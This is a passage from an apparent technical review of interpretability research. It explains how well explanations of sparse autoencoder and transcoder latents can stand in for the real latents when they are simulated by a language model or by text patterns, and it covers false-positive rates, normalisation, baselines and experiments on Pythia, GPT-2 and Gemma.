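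The compute-equivalent measure is hard to use because it requires the losses of smaller or less trained models of the same kind, which outsiders don't have for most models. Fitting the curve precisely is also difficult. Paulo and Belrose didn't need the curve because the developers of Pythia had saved copies of the model at many points in its training. They looked for the copy whose loss matched that of their altered model, but the match was approximate because the copies' losses on the test prompts did not fall steadily during training. Models with equal loss can also behave differently. GPT-4 with an SAE in it may have lost quite different abilities from those that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never acquired.

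### The dictionary's own error

The SAE does this damage before anyone simulates anything. Even perfectly simulated latents only give the reconstruction ĥ, not the original activation h. The total rise in loss therefore has two parts:

simulated loss − clean loss = (SAE loss − clean loss) + (simulated loss − SAE loss)

Explanations and the simulator affect only the loss added by simulating the latents. The loss added by the SAE or transcoder itself limits how well the substituted network can perform. Even with perfect explanations for all 16 million latents of the GPT-4 SAE, the rewritten model would still have the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia 160M, the transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a copy that had seen 25% of the training data. Their residual-stream SAE did worse, matching a copy that had seen about 10%. The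 limit isn't mathematically strict, because simulated values could by luck give a lower loss than the real latents, but this can't be relied on.

Larger dictionaries raise the ceiling only slowly. Shi and colleagues cite a fit by Engels and colleagues for SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the activations' variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

for a dictionary of n latents. The formula gives about 25% for 131,000 latents and 22% for a million. No dictionary, however large, would get below 18.6%, though this last figure extrapolates well beyond the sizes that anyone measured.

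In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues found that about half of the error was linearly predictable from the original activation, so it isn't just noise. Larger SAEs also mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. The paper suggests that the SAE itself introduces part of the error and that another part consists of features it has not learned. If so, the missing features have no latents that a substitution test could replace with simulated ones.

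Experimenters can avoid the ceiling by adding the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this in its work on circuits, which are the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. It computes e = h − ĥ on the clean input and adds this to the decoder's output, so the model with the SAE in it gives exactly the same outputs as the original. In a substitution test with simulated latents s in place of the real latents z, the network would then receive

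ĥ + D(s − z) + e = h + D(s − z)

All remaining damage would come from the simulation, which is useful for comparing explanations. But the network would be relying on e, a real activation that nobody has explained, so a good result would be much weaker evidence that people understand the layer.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors in the residual stream of GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions far more than random errors of the same size. He compared each SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions, depending on the layer, and the loss also rose more. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to alter the activations in ways the network is especially sensitive to.

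Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but then made a fairer comparison. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the network is presumably more sensitive to those. Lee and Heimersheim generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the disturbance. Against this baseline, most of the gap disappeared. In layer 6, the SAE errors and the random disturbances did nearly the same damage, although this varied considerably between layers.

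*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the milder view. It moves an activation step by step towards a target and records the step at which the model's output changes fastest. The fastest change came after 41.1 steps on average when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was a random vector. Reconstructions behave mostly like real activations, with a small systematic shift.

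SAE errors do more damage than their size suggests, probably because they lie in directions that the network uses rather than because they are harmful in some special way. The simulator's errors should also do outsized damage, since each time it wrongly predicts that a feature is active, it adds that feature's decoder direction to the activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that decoder directions affected the output more than evenly distributed random directions in every SAE they tried.

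The fraction of variance explained is a poor guide to how much replacing activations damages a model's predictions. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from GPT-2 in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) used 593 latents to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Simulating those 593 latents perfectly would improve the variance explained but hardly change the predictions.

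### The comparisons a sound test needs

A low loss with simulated latents supports the explanations only if nothing simpler would produce the same result. The following runs, all on the same text, cover the main alternatives.

| Run | What the network receives | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | The original activations | Mistaking the model's ordinary loss for damage |
| Real SAE or transcoder | The decoder's output from the real latents | Blaming the explanations for the dictionary's error |
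| Zero ablation | Zeros | Success at a layer that the network hardly needs |
| Average ablation | The layer's average activation | Success from supplying only the constant part |
| Shuffled explanations | Simulated latents, each based on another latent's explanation | Success from realistic-looking values that don't depend on the right explanation |
| No explanation | Simulated latents based on the text alone | Success from the simulator's own guesses about the text |

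Shuffling is especially important when the experimenter calibrates the simulator. Calibration uses real activations to adjust each latent's predicted values, for example so that the simulated latent is active as often as the real one. This improves the result even if the explanation is useless. A shuffled run should keep the calibration and swap explanations only between latents that are active about equally often. Any advantage of the correct explanations over the shuffled ones then comes from their content.

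Without an explanation, the simplest strategy is to predict that every latent is inactive. This baseline is hard to beat because most latents are inactive on nearly every token, and Paulo and Belrose point out that it would do only slightly worse than their simulator. It should be run separately from zero ablation, because the decoder still adds its constant vector c and a transcoder with a skip connection still passes on part of the input. A similar problem arises when simulators predict a model's outputs but ignore their explanations.

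Another useful control is to replace the dictionary itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values or can move only slightly from them. According to Shi and colleagues, these versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. If explanations of their latents did as well as those of trained latents in a substitution test, success on the test would not depend on having found the network's features. But the trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, so their maximum score on such a test would probably be higher.

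### What a pass would show

If the network ran almost as well on simulated latents as on real ones, and much better than in any control run, that would be good evidence that the explanations capture when the latents are active and how strongly. But the test replaces only the encoder, so the decoder and all later layers would remain unexplained.

Knowing when a latent is active doesn't always make its effect clear. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect researchers would expect from a latent's activity at the end of a prompt with the effect of setting it to zero. In 213 of the 548 cases where zeroing the latent made a noticeable difference, it was never active at the final token, so its influence must have come from earlier tokens through the later layers. A substitution test runs those layers as usual, so nobody has to describe what they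 do.

The result also depends on the simulator's abilities. For the latent that "promotes feminine pronouns", a strong language model can mark every place where it would itself expect "she" or "her". The network might then run well even though nobody had learned how its earlier layers recognise such places. This would show that the explanation is sufficient for that simulator, but a person might not be able to use it.

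A network could also pass with some wrong explanations, because errors in different latents can cancel. Suppose one latent is active at "don't stop" and another at "can't stop", and their decoder directions are nearly the same. A simulator that always swaps the two gets both wrong, but the decoder still outputs almost the same vector. Replacing the latents one at a time, or in small groups, would reveal the mistake.

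Errors can also cancel between tokens. If the clean model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at two places, and the altered model gives 0.8 at one and 0.3125 at the other, the average loss is unchanged. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, take the absolute change in loss for each passage before averaging, so gains on one passage can't offset losses on another, although they still can within a passage. KL divergence, computed at each token, avoids the problem because it is never negative.

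Averages over ordinary text also hide damage that is rare but severe. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and a wrong explanation raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss rises by 0.0002, which is too small for an experiment of this kind to detect. Paulo and Belrose reported the median absolute change in loss because a few very large values dominated the average. The median shows the typical damage more clearly, but the model can do extremely badly on almost half of the prompts without affecting it. Experimenters who care about a rare feature have to test it on text chosen to activate it, and report the worst cases along with the average.

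## Experiments that replaced features with simulated ones

Before anyone simulated the latents of an SAE, researchers at OpenAI rebuilt by hand a small group of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They wrote new weights to compute the same features starting from the pixels, without using English explanations or a simulator.

### Curve detectors written by hand

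In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer called 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Together they cover nearly the full range of orientations. Brightness, colour and texture have little effect on their responses.

Cammarata checked this description on one neuron by sorting more than 800 images by eye, without seeing the neuron's values. Images that activated the neuron strongly showed curves at the right orientation. But weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation. The article attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, since many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. A person simulating the neuron by eye would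 overlook them too, and the network would lose part of the signal even though the explanation was right. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change the neuron's value dramatically, which nobody would predict from the words "a curve at this angle".

To learn how InceptionV1 computes the neurons they wanted to rebuild, the group traced the weights back through five layers and sorted the neurons they found into families. Small edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the curve detectors in 3b. A curve detector adds up the outputs of line detectors oriented along the curve's tangent, so a line raises its activation only if it matches the curve's direction at that point.

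*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) described the next step as a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for recreating a program without copying its code. One of the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, without looking at the values in the original. The result had hundreds of neurons and about 50,000 weights. The researcher didn't have to choose each weight separately, because the ten curve detectors are nearly the same detector at ten angles, and many of the line detectors that feed them are also rotated versions of one another. This repetition reduced the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50.

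*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the hand-written neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves, which are computer-drawn arcs of known radius and orientation. The two approximately matched across a range of radii and orientations. But the hand-written neurons lacked the natural neurons' tolerance for colour and texture, which are both common in photographs. Like OpenAI's later correlation score, the comparison covers only activations. It doesn't measure how many photographs InceptionV1 would classify correctly if it ran on the hand-written neurons.

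*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical study of this kind of explanation, concludes from the match that the researchers had correctly worked out how the circuit is organised. The match shows that the algorithm they described can produce such responses. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because quite different weights can give similar responses to simple drawings. The researchers' tracing of the real weights is better evidence that it does.

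An explanation in a substitution test only has to specify when a latent is active, but the Python program in the curve work also had to specify how to compute a neuron's activation from an image. The group expected the ten neurons to take a week but spent months on them. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

### Text patterns in place of latents

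An SAE with thousands of latents has too many for researchers to spend months on each. Gao and colleagues therefore used explanations that a computer can both write and apply. They produced them with an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method from Foote and colleagues that describes a latent as a collection of short text patterns.

N2G starts from passages in which the latent is active. It removes tokens from the start of each passage to find the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. For example, a latent might be active at "stop" in "please don't stop", where GPT-2 splits "don't" into the tokens "don" and "'t". If "'t stop" meets the threshold but "stop" alone does not, N2G keeps "'t stop" as the pattern.

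It then replaces the tokens in the pattern, one at a time, with a padding token. If the latent stays active, N2G puts a wildcard that matches anything in that position. The pattern for a latent that responds to ranges might become "from [anything] to". Finally, N2G adds padding at the beginning to check whether the latent depends on the phrase's position in the text. Gao and colleagues built each description from at most 16 activations of the latent.

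To simulate the latent, a program searches new text for the patterns and predicts a value wherever one matches. This takes so little compute that the researchers could measure how often a pattern matched where the latent was inactive, which would have taken a huge amount of compute with GPT-4 as the simulator. It also rules out success from the simulator's own guesses about the text, because the program only matches patterns. The patterns varied greatly in quality. Of the two latents that the paper shows in detail, one had patterns with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other had patterns with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

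To bring the predicted values s to the scale of the true values a, Gao and colleagues multiplied each latent's predictions by

E[sa] / E[s²]

where E is the average over a set of training tokens. To see where this factor comes from, write k for the multiplier and expand the average squared error:

E[(a − ks)²] = E[a²] − 2kE[sa] + k²E[s²]

The derivative of the error with respect to k is −2E[sa] + 2kE[s²]. It is zero when k = E[sa] / E[s²], so this factor gives the smallest error of any single multiplier.

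Suppose the pattern "'t stop" matches 50 times in the training tokens. In 40 of the matches the text has "don't" or "can't" and the latent's value is 10. In the other ten it has "won't" and the value is 0. If N2G predicts 10 every time, the factor is (40 × 100) / (50 × 100) = 0.8, which lowers each prediction to 8. The squared errors then total 800, compared with 1,000 for the unscaled predictions and 4,000 for predicting zero everywhere. A less reliable pattern gets a smaller factor. If the latent is never active on a pattern's matches, the factor is 0 and the pattern has no effect. On the tokens used to set the factor, a scaled pattern therefore never has a larger squared error than predicting zero.

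Gao and colleagues ran the substitution test with these scaled predictions on SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They compared the results with explaining only bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens), which is enough to predict the next token from the current one but ignores earlier context. The N2G explanations accounted for more of GPT-2 small than bigrams did, so the patterns captured some information about context. This is a real result, but bigrams are a weak baseline because even a small language model relies on much more than the current token.

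Larger SAEs gave a lower loss, and so did SAEs with fewer latents active at a time. These sparser SAEs reconstruct the activations less accurately, which should raise the loss, but their latents were apparently so much easier to match with patterns that the loss was still lower.

Gao and colleagues also tried a dense SAE, with 512 of its 2,048 latents active on each token. A latent that is active on nearly every token is trivial to describe if the score counts only whether it is active, so N2G seemed to explain these latents very well. But such a description gives little idea of the latent's value. Running the network on the simulated values corrects for this, since the decoder uses those values.

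N2G can express only very simple patterns. It would need an endless list of phrases to describe a latent that responds to a topic or a tone of voice. English can describe such a latent in a few words, but then the simulator has to be able to interpret English.

### A language model in place of an encoder

Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3 Instruct 8B, a fairly small language model, to simulate features in Pythia 160M, replacing part of its sixth layer. They first trained a transcoder with a skip connection on the layer's MLP, using eight billion tokens from Pythia's training data. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, and the TopK rule keeps 32 of them active on each token. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent.

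Llama then replaced the encoder. For each latent, it received the explanation and a passage with the last token marked, and rated how strongly that token fitted the explanation. The prompt specified a whole number from 0 to 9, although the paper's main text gives the range as zero to ten. According to the prompt, most tokens should have no relation to the explanation, low ratings should be more common than high ones, and a 9 was only for an exact match.

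Paulo and Belrose did not use the single number that Llama would have written. They recorded the probability it assigned to each of the ten numbers and took the expected value:

r = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

Suppose Llama gives a probability of 90% to 0, 5% to 1, 3% to 5 and 2% to 9. The rating is the probability-weighted average, 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.38. Averaging lets the experimenter rank two tokens that would otherwise both be rated 0. But it also gives nearly every latent a rating above zero on nearly every token, while in the real transcoder all but 32 latents are exactly zero on each token.

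Llama rated only the last token of each passage, so the earlier tokens kept their original activations, which later layers could still use through attention. If the features were simulated at every token, errors at earlier tokens would also affect the last one, and the damage would presumably be greater.

Even so, the experiment was expensive. One passage requires 32,768 ratings, one for each latent, and 10,000 passages require about 327 million.

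### Quantile normalisation

Llama predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often, and when Paulo and Belrose fed the raw ratings to the decoder, Pythia's loss rose to about that of a model that has barely begun training. With these ratings, they could not replace even 20% of the latents without hurting the model's performance.

Their remedy was quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's ratings and replaces their values. The highest rating becomes the latent's highest true value, the second highest becomes the second highest true value, and so on down. In symbols, the normalised value for a rating r is

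F_true⁻¹(F_pred(r))

Here F_pred(r) is the share of the latent's ratings that are no higher than r. F_true⁻¹ converts that share into the true activation at the same rank. Paulo and Belrose fitted this conversion separately for each latent.

The table shows an invented example with ten tokens. The latent is active at "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop", with values of 10 and 6. Llama is given only the explanation "the word 'stop'".

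| Token | True value | Llama's rating | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 8.2 | 10 |
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 10 | 7.9 | 6 |
| "stop" in "can't stop" | 6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| "halt" | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| "finish" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Five unrelated tokens | 0 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 |

The true values are 10, 6 and eight zeros, so the normalised values are the same ten numbers. All ten ratings were above zero, but only two of the normalised values are, which removes seven of the eight false alarms. The remaining false alarm, at "bus stop", gets the largest value, and the real activation at "can't stop" becomes zero. Normalisation raises specificity and lowers sensitivity in this way whenever the simulator ranks some inactive tokens above active ones.

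The normalised values in the table also do slightly worse than predicting zero for all ten tokens. Their squared errors add up to 152, compared with 136 for the zeros.

After normalisation, a latent's predictions have the same mean and variance σ² as its true values. If their correlation with the true values is ρ, the average squared error is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Predicting the mean every time gives an error of σ², so the simulated latent is better than a constant only if ρ is above 0.5. That correlation is hard for automatically written explanations to reach, so simulated latents must often do worse than a constant.

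The factor that Gao and colleagues used has no such threshold, because it shrinks unreliable predictions. It would multiply the normalised values in the table by 0.44 and reduce the squared error to about 110. It could not have replaced quantile normalisation, because multiplying a small rating by a constant doesn't make it zero, so the false alarms would have remained. Applying it after quantile normalisation might have helped, but squared error is only a rough guide to the change in loss, so the size of any improvement is hard to guess.

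Normalisation makes each latent active about as often as it should be over many tokens, but it doesn't control how many latents are active on any one token. Some tokens may have 60 active latents and others 10. Paulo and Belrose therefore then applied the TopK rule to the simulated latents too, again keeping 32. This removes the surplus from a token with 60 active latents but doesn't add the missing ones to a token with 10.

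### What the rewritten model lost

The unaltered Pythia had a loss of 3.19 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token on the test passages, which corresponds to a probability of about 4% for the right token. Paulo and Belrose found that simulating and normalising all 32,768 latents raised the loss to that of a Pythia copy trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss by about as much.

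Even with its real latents, the transcoder reduced the model's performance to that of the 25% copy. Removing the MLP's output entirely reduced it to around that of the 10–15% copy. This range is small because Pythia performs fairly well without this MLP at one token, so good explanations could improve the result only a little. The simulated latents still performed almost as badly as no MLP at all, even with some help from the skip connection, which is lost when the MLP's output is zeroed.

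Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the latents with values simulated by Llama and left the rest unchanged. They chose which latents to replace either at random or by detection score, starting with the best explained. Replacing random latents did more damage than setting them to zero. The damage was smaller when they replaced the best-explained latents first.

The advantage of the high-scoring latents is consistent with detection scores measuring something real, and Llama's predictions were more accurate for these latents. But this doesn't prove that the better explanations caused the smaller loss. High-scoring latents might also be active less often or matter less to the output, in which case replacing them would do less harm regardless of their explanations. The fair comparison is between simulating a group of latents and zeroing that same group.

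Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, which they trained in the same way but without a skip connection and tested on 1,000 passages. Llama's predictions were again only slightly better than predicting that every latent is inactive. This is a worse result for an SAE than for a transcoder, because a residual-stream SAE with no active latents also removes what the earlier layers computed at the last token, so the later layers can recover only what is available from the tokens before it.

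### Matching the distribution exactly

According to the paper's abstract, the damage was statistically similar to that of zeroing the MLP, and according to its conclusion, the method could not beat zeroing. But the results section and an appendix report a version that did. The versions differ in their normalisation target, the list of true values that the ratings have to match.

In the main experiment, Paulo and Belrose took the conversion's target from true activations on ten million tokens, which are easy to collect because they require only the transcoder. Llama's ratings are harder to collect, so the other half of the conversion came from 10,000 passages with one rated token each. An average latent is active on 32 out of 32,768 occasions, or about once in 1,000 tokens, so it would be active only about ten times in this sample. With 1,000 passages it would be active about once, and the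 damage was much greater when Paulo and Belrose tried a sample of that size.

In the other version, the target was the latent's true activations on the same passages Llama had rated. The loss improved significantly, and the rewritten model did better than one without the MLP.

Exact matching has an unfair advantage because it uses the true activations in the passages, which the explanation does not provide. Consider a latent that is active once in 5,000 tokens. At the rate measured over the ten million tokens, it should activate twice in 10,000 passages, so the normalisation leaves about two predictions above zero. There is a 14% chance that the passages contain no activations, in which case both predictions are false alarms. Exact matching removes them by setting the target to zero throughout.

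Exact matching fixes only the number and size of a latent's activations, though, and Llama's ranking still determines which tokens get them. Random rankings would put the right values on the wrong tokens, which should do more harm than leaving the latents at zero. The improvement over zeroing therefore suggests that the explanations carried some usable information, even if part of that improvement may come from the skip connection.

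The two results are compatible if the abstract refers to the main experiment, in which a small sample made the calibration poor. Paulo and Belrose expected that with more data the two versions would converge and the rewritten model would beat zeroing without any knowledge of the test passages. They thought 100,000 passages would be enough, but they could not afford the roughly 3.3 billion ratings needed for a single layer of a small model.

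## Why the simulated features fail

Paulo and Belrose blamed their result mainly on false positives, inactive latents that Llama labeled active. In their transcoder, inactive latents outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so a simulator that mislabels only 1% of the inactive latents still produces about ten false positives for every active latent.

### Counting the false positives

Suppose a dictionary has N latents and k of them are active on a given token. A simulator with sensitivity s correctly identifies sk of these. If its specificity is c, it also wrongly calls (1 − c)(N − k) inactive latents active. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is therefore

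precision = sk / (sk + (1 − c)(N − k))

The Pythia transcoder has N = 32,768 and k = 32. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99, the simulator finds 16 of the 32 active latents and adds about 327 false positives, so its precision is just under 5%.

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 0.5 and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | True positives | False positives | Precision |
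|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 6,547 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 16 | 3,274 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 16 | 327 | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 16 | 33 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 16 | 16 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 16 | 3 | 83% |

False positives fall to the number of true ones only at a specificity of about 99.95%. This is also roughly where simulating the latents begins to do better than setting them all to zero. To see why, suppose that every active latent has the same value and that the decoder's directions are at right angles to one another. Each mistake then adds the same amount to the squared error of the decoder's output. Setting everything to zero makes k mistakes, because it misses every active latent. The simulator misses (1 − s)k latents and adds (1 − c)(N − k) false positives, so it makes fewer mistakes only if

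(1 − c)(N − k) < sk

which is the same as a precision above 50%. At a specificity of 99% the simulator makes 343 mistakes, compared with 32 for setting everything to zero. Real decoder directions aren't at right angles and real values differ, so the true break-even point will be somewhat different, but a gap of this size leaves little room for doubt.

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%. Quantile normalisation removed most of the resulting false positives, but it also removed many correct predictions.

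### Testing each part of the task separately

EleutherAI ran a diagnostic study on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, using a layer 11 SAE with 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active on a typical token. In early trials, replacing the whole encoder with a simulator had almost completely destroyed the model's performance, so the researchers helped the simulator with some parts of the task and measured how well it did the rest.

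The researchers first tested how many active latents the model needs, without using the simulator. On 100 passages of 64 tokens, they kept some of the active latents at their true values and set the others to zero. Keeping only the strongest latents, fewer than half of the total, recovered a large part of the loss. With the strongest 20%, about ten latents per token, the KL divergence from the clean model was of the same order of magnitude as with all 50. When the researchers chose latents at random, they had to keep most of them. This is encouraging for simulation because strong activations are also the easiest to predict. But the divergence with only the strongest 20% could still be several times larger than with all 50, and the researchers thought that the model's abilities had probably suffered.

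The next experiment measured sensitivity. Llama 3.1 8B received a 32-token passage and the explanation of one latent, and predicted whether the latent was active on the last token. It did this for every active latent and for 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. The table gives averages over more than 1,000 passages, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Simulator and explanations | Sensitivity | F1 | AUC |
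|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, explanations from the full range of activations | 0.42 (0.28–0.54) | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B, explanations from the strongest activations | 0.34 (0.22–0.44) | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.28 (0.18–0.36) | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B, also shown the fuzzing score | 0.58 (0.44–0.71) | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B, also shown the detection score | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.28 | 0.84 |
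| Llama 70B | 0.44 (0.29–0.56) | 0.27 | 0.84 |

F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number that is high only if both are high. In the first row, a sensitivity of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.24 imply a precision of roughly 17%, which is low even though this test included only 1,000 of the inactive latents. Over the whole dictionary, Llama's specificity of about 90% gives some 13,000 false positives for 21 correct predictions, a precision of 0.16%. EleutherAI estimated that a simulator would need a specificity of 99.9% to 99.99%.

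Showing Llama the explanation's fuzzing or detection score raised sensitivity more than using a model nearly nine times the size. The score contains no information about the passage, so it can help only by indicating how reliable the explanation is, which lets the simulator give more weight to good explanations than to bad ones. Scores are therefore useful for calibration, but the gain does not mean that anyone understands the latents better.

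The researchers also checked whether the latents Llama wrongly chose were similar to the correct ones. They paired the latents it had picked with the truly active ones so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible, which is the most forgiving way to compare the two sets. They found no evidence that Llama was picking latents with similar directions.

They then ran Gemma with only the latents that Llama had correctly identified, set to their true values. As expected, methods with higher sensitivity had a lower median KL divergence, but the results varied widely between passages. The divergence could exceed 10 nats when Llama missed some of the strongest latents, even if it found more than half of the active ones. At 10 nats, the altered model assigns about 22,000 times less probability than the clean model, on a geometric average, to the tokens the clean model predicts.

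In the last experiment, Llama rated how strongly each latent was active, from 0 to 9, and was given only latents that really were active. Its ratings had a correlation of between 0.16 and 0.21 with the true values, depending on the method, and of only about 0.1 with each value's rank in the latent's own distribution. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation. This is probably the least damaging of Llama's failures, because an experimenter could ignore the ratings and give each active latent its average active value. But this would partly misorder the active latents by strength on a particular token, and Gemma depends heavily on the strongest ones.

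### Why a stricter threshold does not help

EleutherAI tried to reduce false positives by calling a latent active only when the simulator was very confident, but this removed true and false positives in nearly the same proportion. With a threshold of 50% probability, Llama called 9,000 latents active and found 40% of the truly active ones. With a threshold of 99.9%, it called about 170 latents active, still more than three times the correct number, and found only about 1% of the truly active ones. The share of its positive predictions that were correct rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

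A threshold can't separate active latents from inactive ones any better than the simulator's ratings do. The AUC in the table measures this separation as the chance that the simulator rates a randomly chosen active latent above a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the two groups' ratings form bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.82 puts their centres about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and the curves overlap so much that any threshold cuts through both. Raising the threshold excludes more active latents but still lets through some of the inactive ones, which are over a thousand times as numerous.

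This simple model fits EleutherAI's result well at the first of its two thresholds. If 9,000 of the 131,000 inactive latents lie above that threshold, the model predicts a sensitivity of 42%, close to the measured 40%. At the stricter threshold, which keeps only Llama's most confident judgements, the model predicts about 4%, and the measured sensitivity was even lower. A simulator would need an AUC of about 0.994 to find half of the active latents with no more false positives than true positives.

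Better calibration alone therefore can't fix the test. The ratings also have to separate active latents from inactive ones much more sharply. They may fail to do so because the explanation is too vague, the simulator is too weak to apply it, or the latent follows no rule that people can state.

### Explanations that fit too much

Automatic explanations tend to be too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) by testing explanations against sentences that closely resemble a latent's activating examples but don't activate it. They got better explanations by splitting each one into components and refining it over several rounds. Paulo and Belrose came to a similar conclusion and suggested showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it has to describe how they differ.

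An explanation can also be true of its latent and still cause false positives, because it is equally true of other latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public collection of 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times. On average, a reader who knows the label is still about as uncertain which latent it describes as if choosing among seven equally likely ones.

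Suppose ten latents in one layer have the explanation "she", and each is active in a different context. The simulator receives the same text and explanation for all ten, so it has to give them equal ratings. When only one is active, the simulator either misses it or adds nine false positives. Detection scoring would hardly reveal this, because it seldom tests a latent on passages that activate the other nine.

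Part of McCann's figure does not matter for a substitution test at a single layer, because the 101 "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 layers and only those at the replaced layer can be confused with one another. The labels also come from a study of a few grammatical behaviours, so they probably repeat more often than labels for a random sample would. Even so, ten latents at one place in the network shared the label "she", and nine at another shared "promotes plural verb forms".

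The experts often knew more than they put in their labels, which averaged three words. Their notes on "plural nouns" latents include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". A simulator given these notes could tell some of these latents apart, so at least some of the vagueness comes from the habit of writing very short explanations.

McCann proposes a score that would expose the problem. For a latent f and a similar latent g, a judge reads f's explanation and two passages, one that activates only f and one that activates only g. The score is the share of passage pairs in which the judge rates the passage that activates f as the better match. An explanation that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet run it on a model and estimates it would take about 32 times as many judgements as a detection score.

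*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides measures that help separate a bad explanation from a bad latent. Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the explanation activate the latent. Purity measures whether the latent's strong activations in ordinary text all involve the described concept. One latent that was active on the phrase "under someone's belt" had the explanation "belt". Its clarity was low because sentences about belts did not activate it, but the latent was consistent and needed only a better explanation. Another latent had an explanation that captured its main concept, but its purity was low because unrelated text also activated it. Rewording the explanation would not make that latent consistent, though a longer explanation could list everything that activates it.

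Explanations are usually chosen by their simulation scores, which doesn't select against false positives. Puri and colleagues took published explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 10% with the best simulation scores. These explanations had only marginally better clarity than average, and their purity was worse.

Shared labels can't explain all the false matches. A specificity of 80% to 90% means that the simulator finds a match for 10% to 20% of explanations on any given token. A latent may have a handful of near-duplicates, or even a hundred, but not the thousands needed to account for this. Either many explanations are loose enough to fit much ordinary text, or the simulator accepts matches that a careful reader would reject.

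### Simulators that misapply explanations

Some evidence suggests that simulators match explanations to text carelessly. Puri and colleagues had several models judge whether a described concept was absent, partly present or clearly present in a passage, and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o judged the concept absent, Llama 3.1 8B agreed 82% of the time, a four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B 89% and GPT-4o mini 93%. The 8B model's figure is close to the 80% specificity in the Pythia experiment, which used the slightly older Llama 3 8B. If GPT-4o's judgements are mostly correct, a simulator of this size produces false positives about 18% of the time even when the explanation clearly does not apply, nearly the 20% rate in the Pythia experiment. EleutherAI's first study of automatic scoring also found that an explanation's detection and fuzzing scores depended on the size of the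 model applying it.

Larger models alone do not solve the problem. In the Gemma study, replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B raised sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.44 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.84. Fine-tuning the small model improved its specificity but lowered its sensitivity, and the AUC hardly changed. These gains are tiny compared with what is needed to reach the 0.99 or so that the test requires. They suggest that most of the 70B model's errors came from the information it was given rather than from its ability to read. But these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. A current model might apply the same explanations with far fewer false alarms, but it still could not distinguish two latents with the same explanation.

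### Recognising a latent without an explanation

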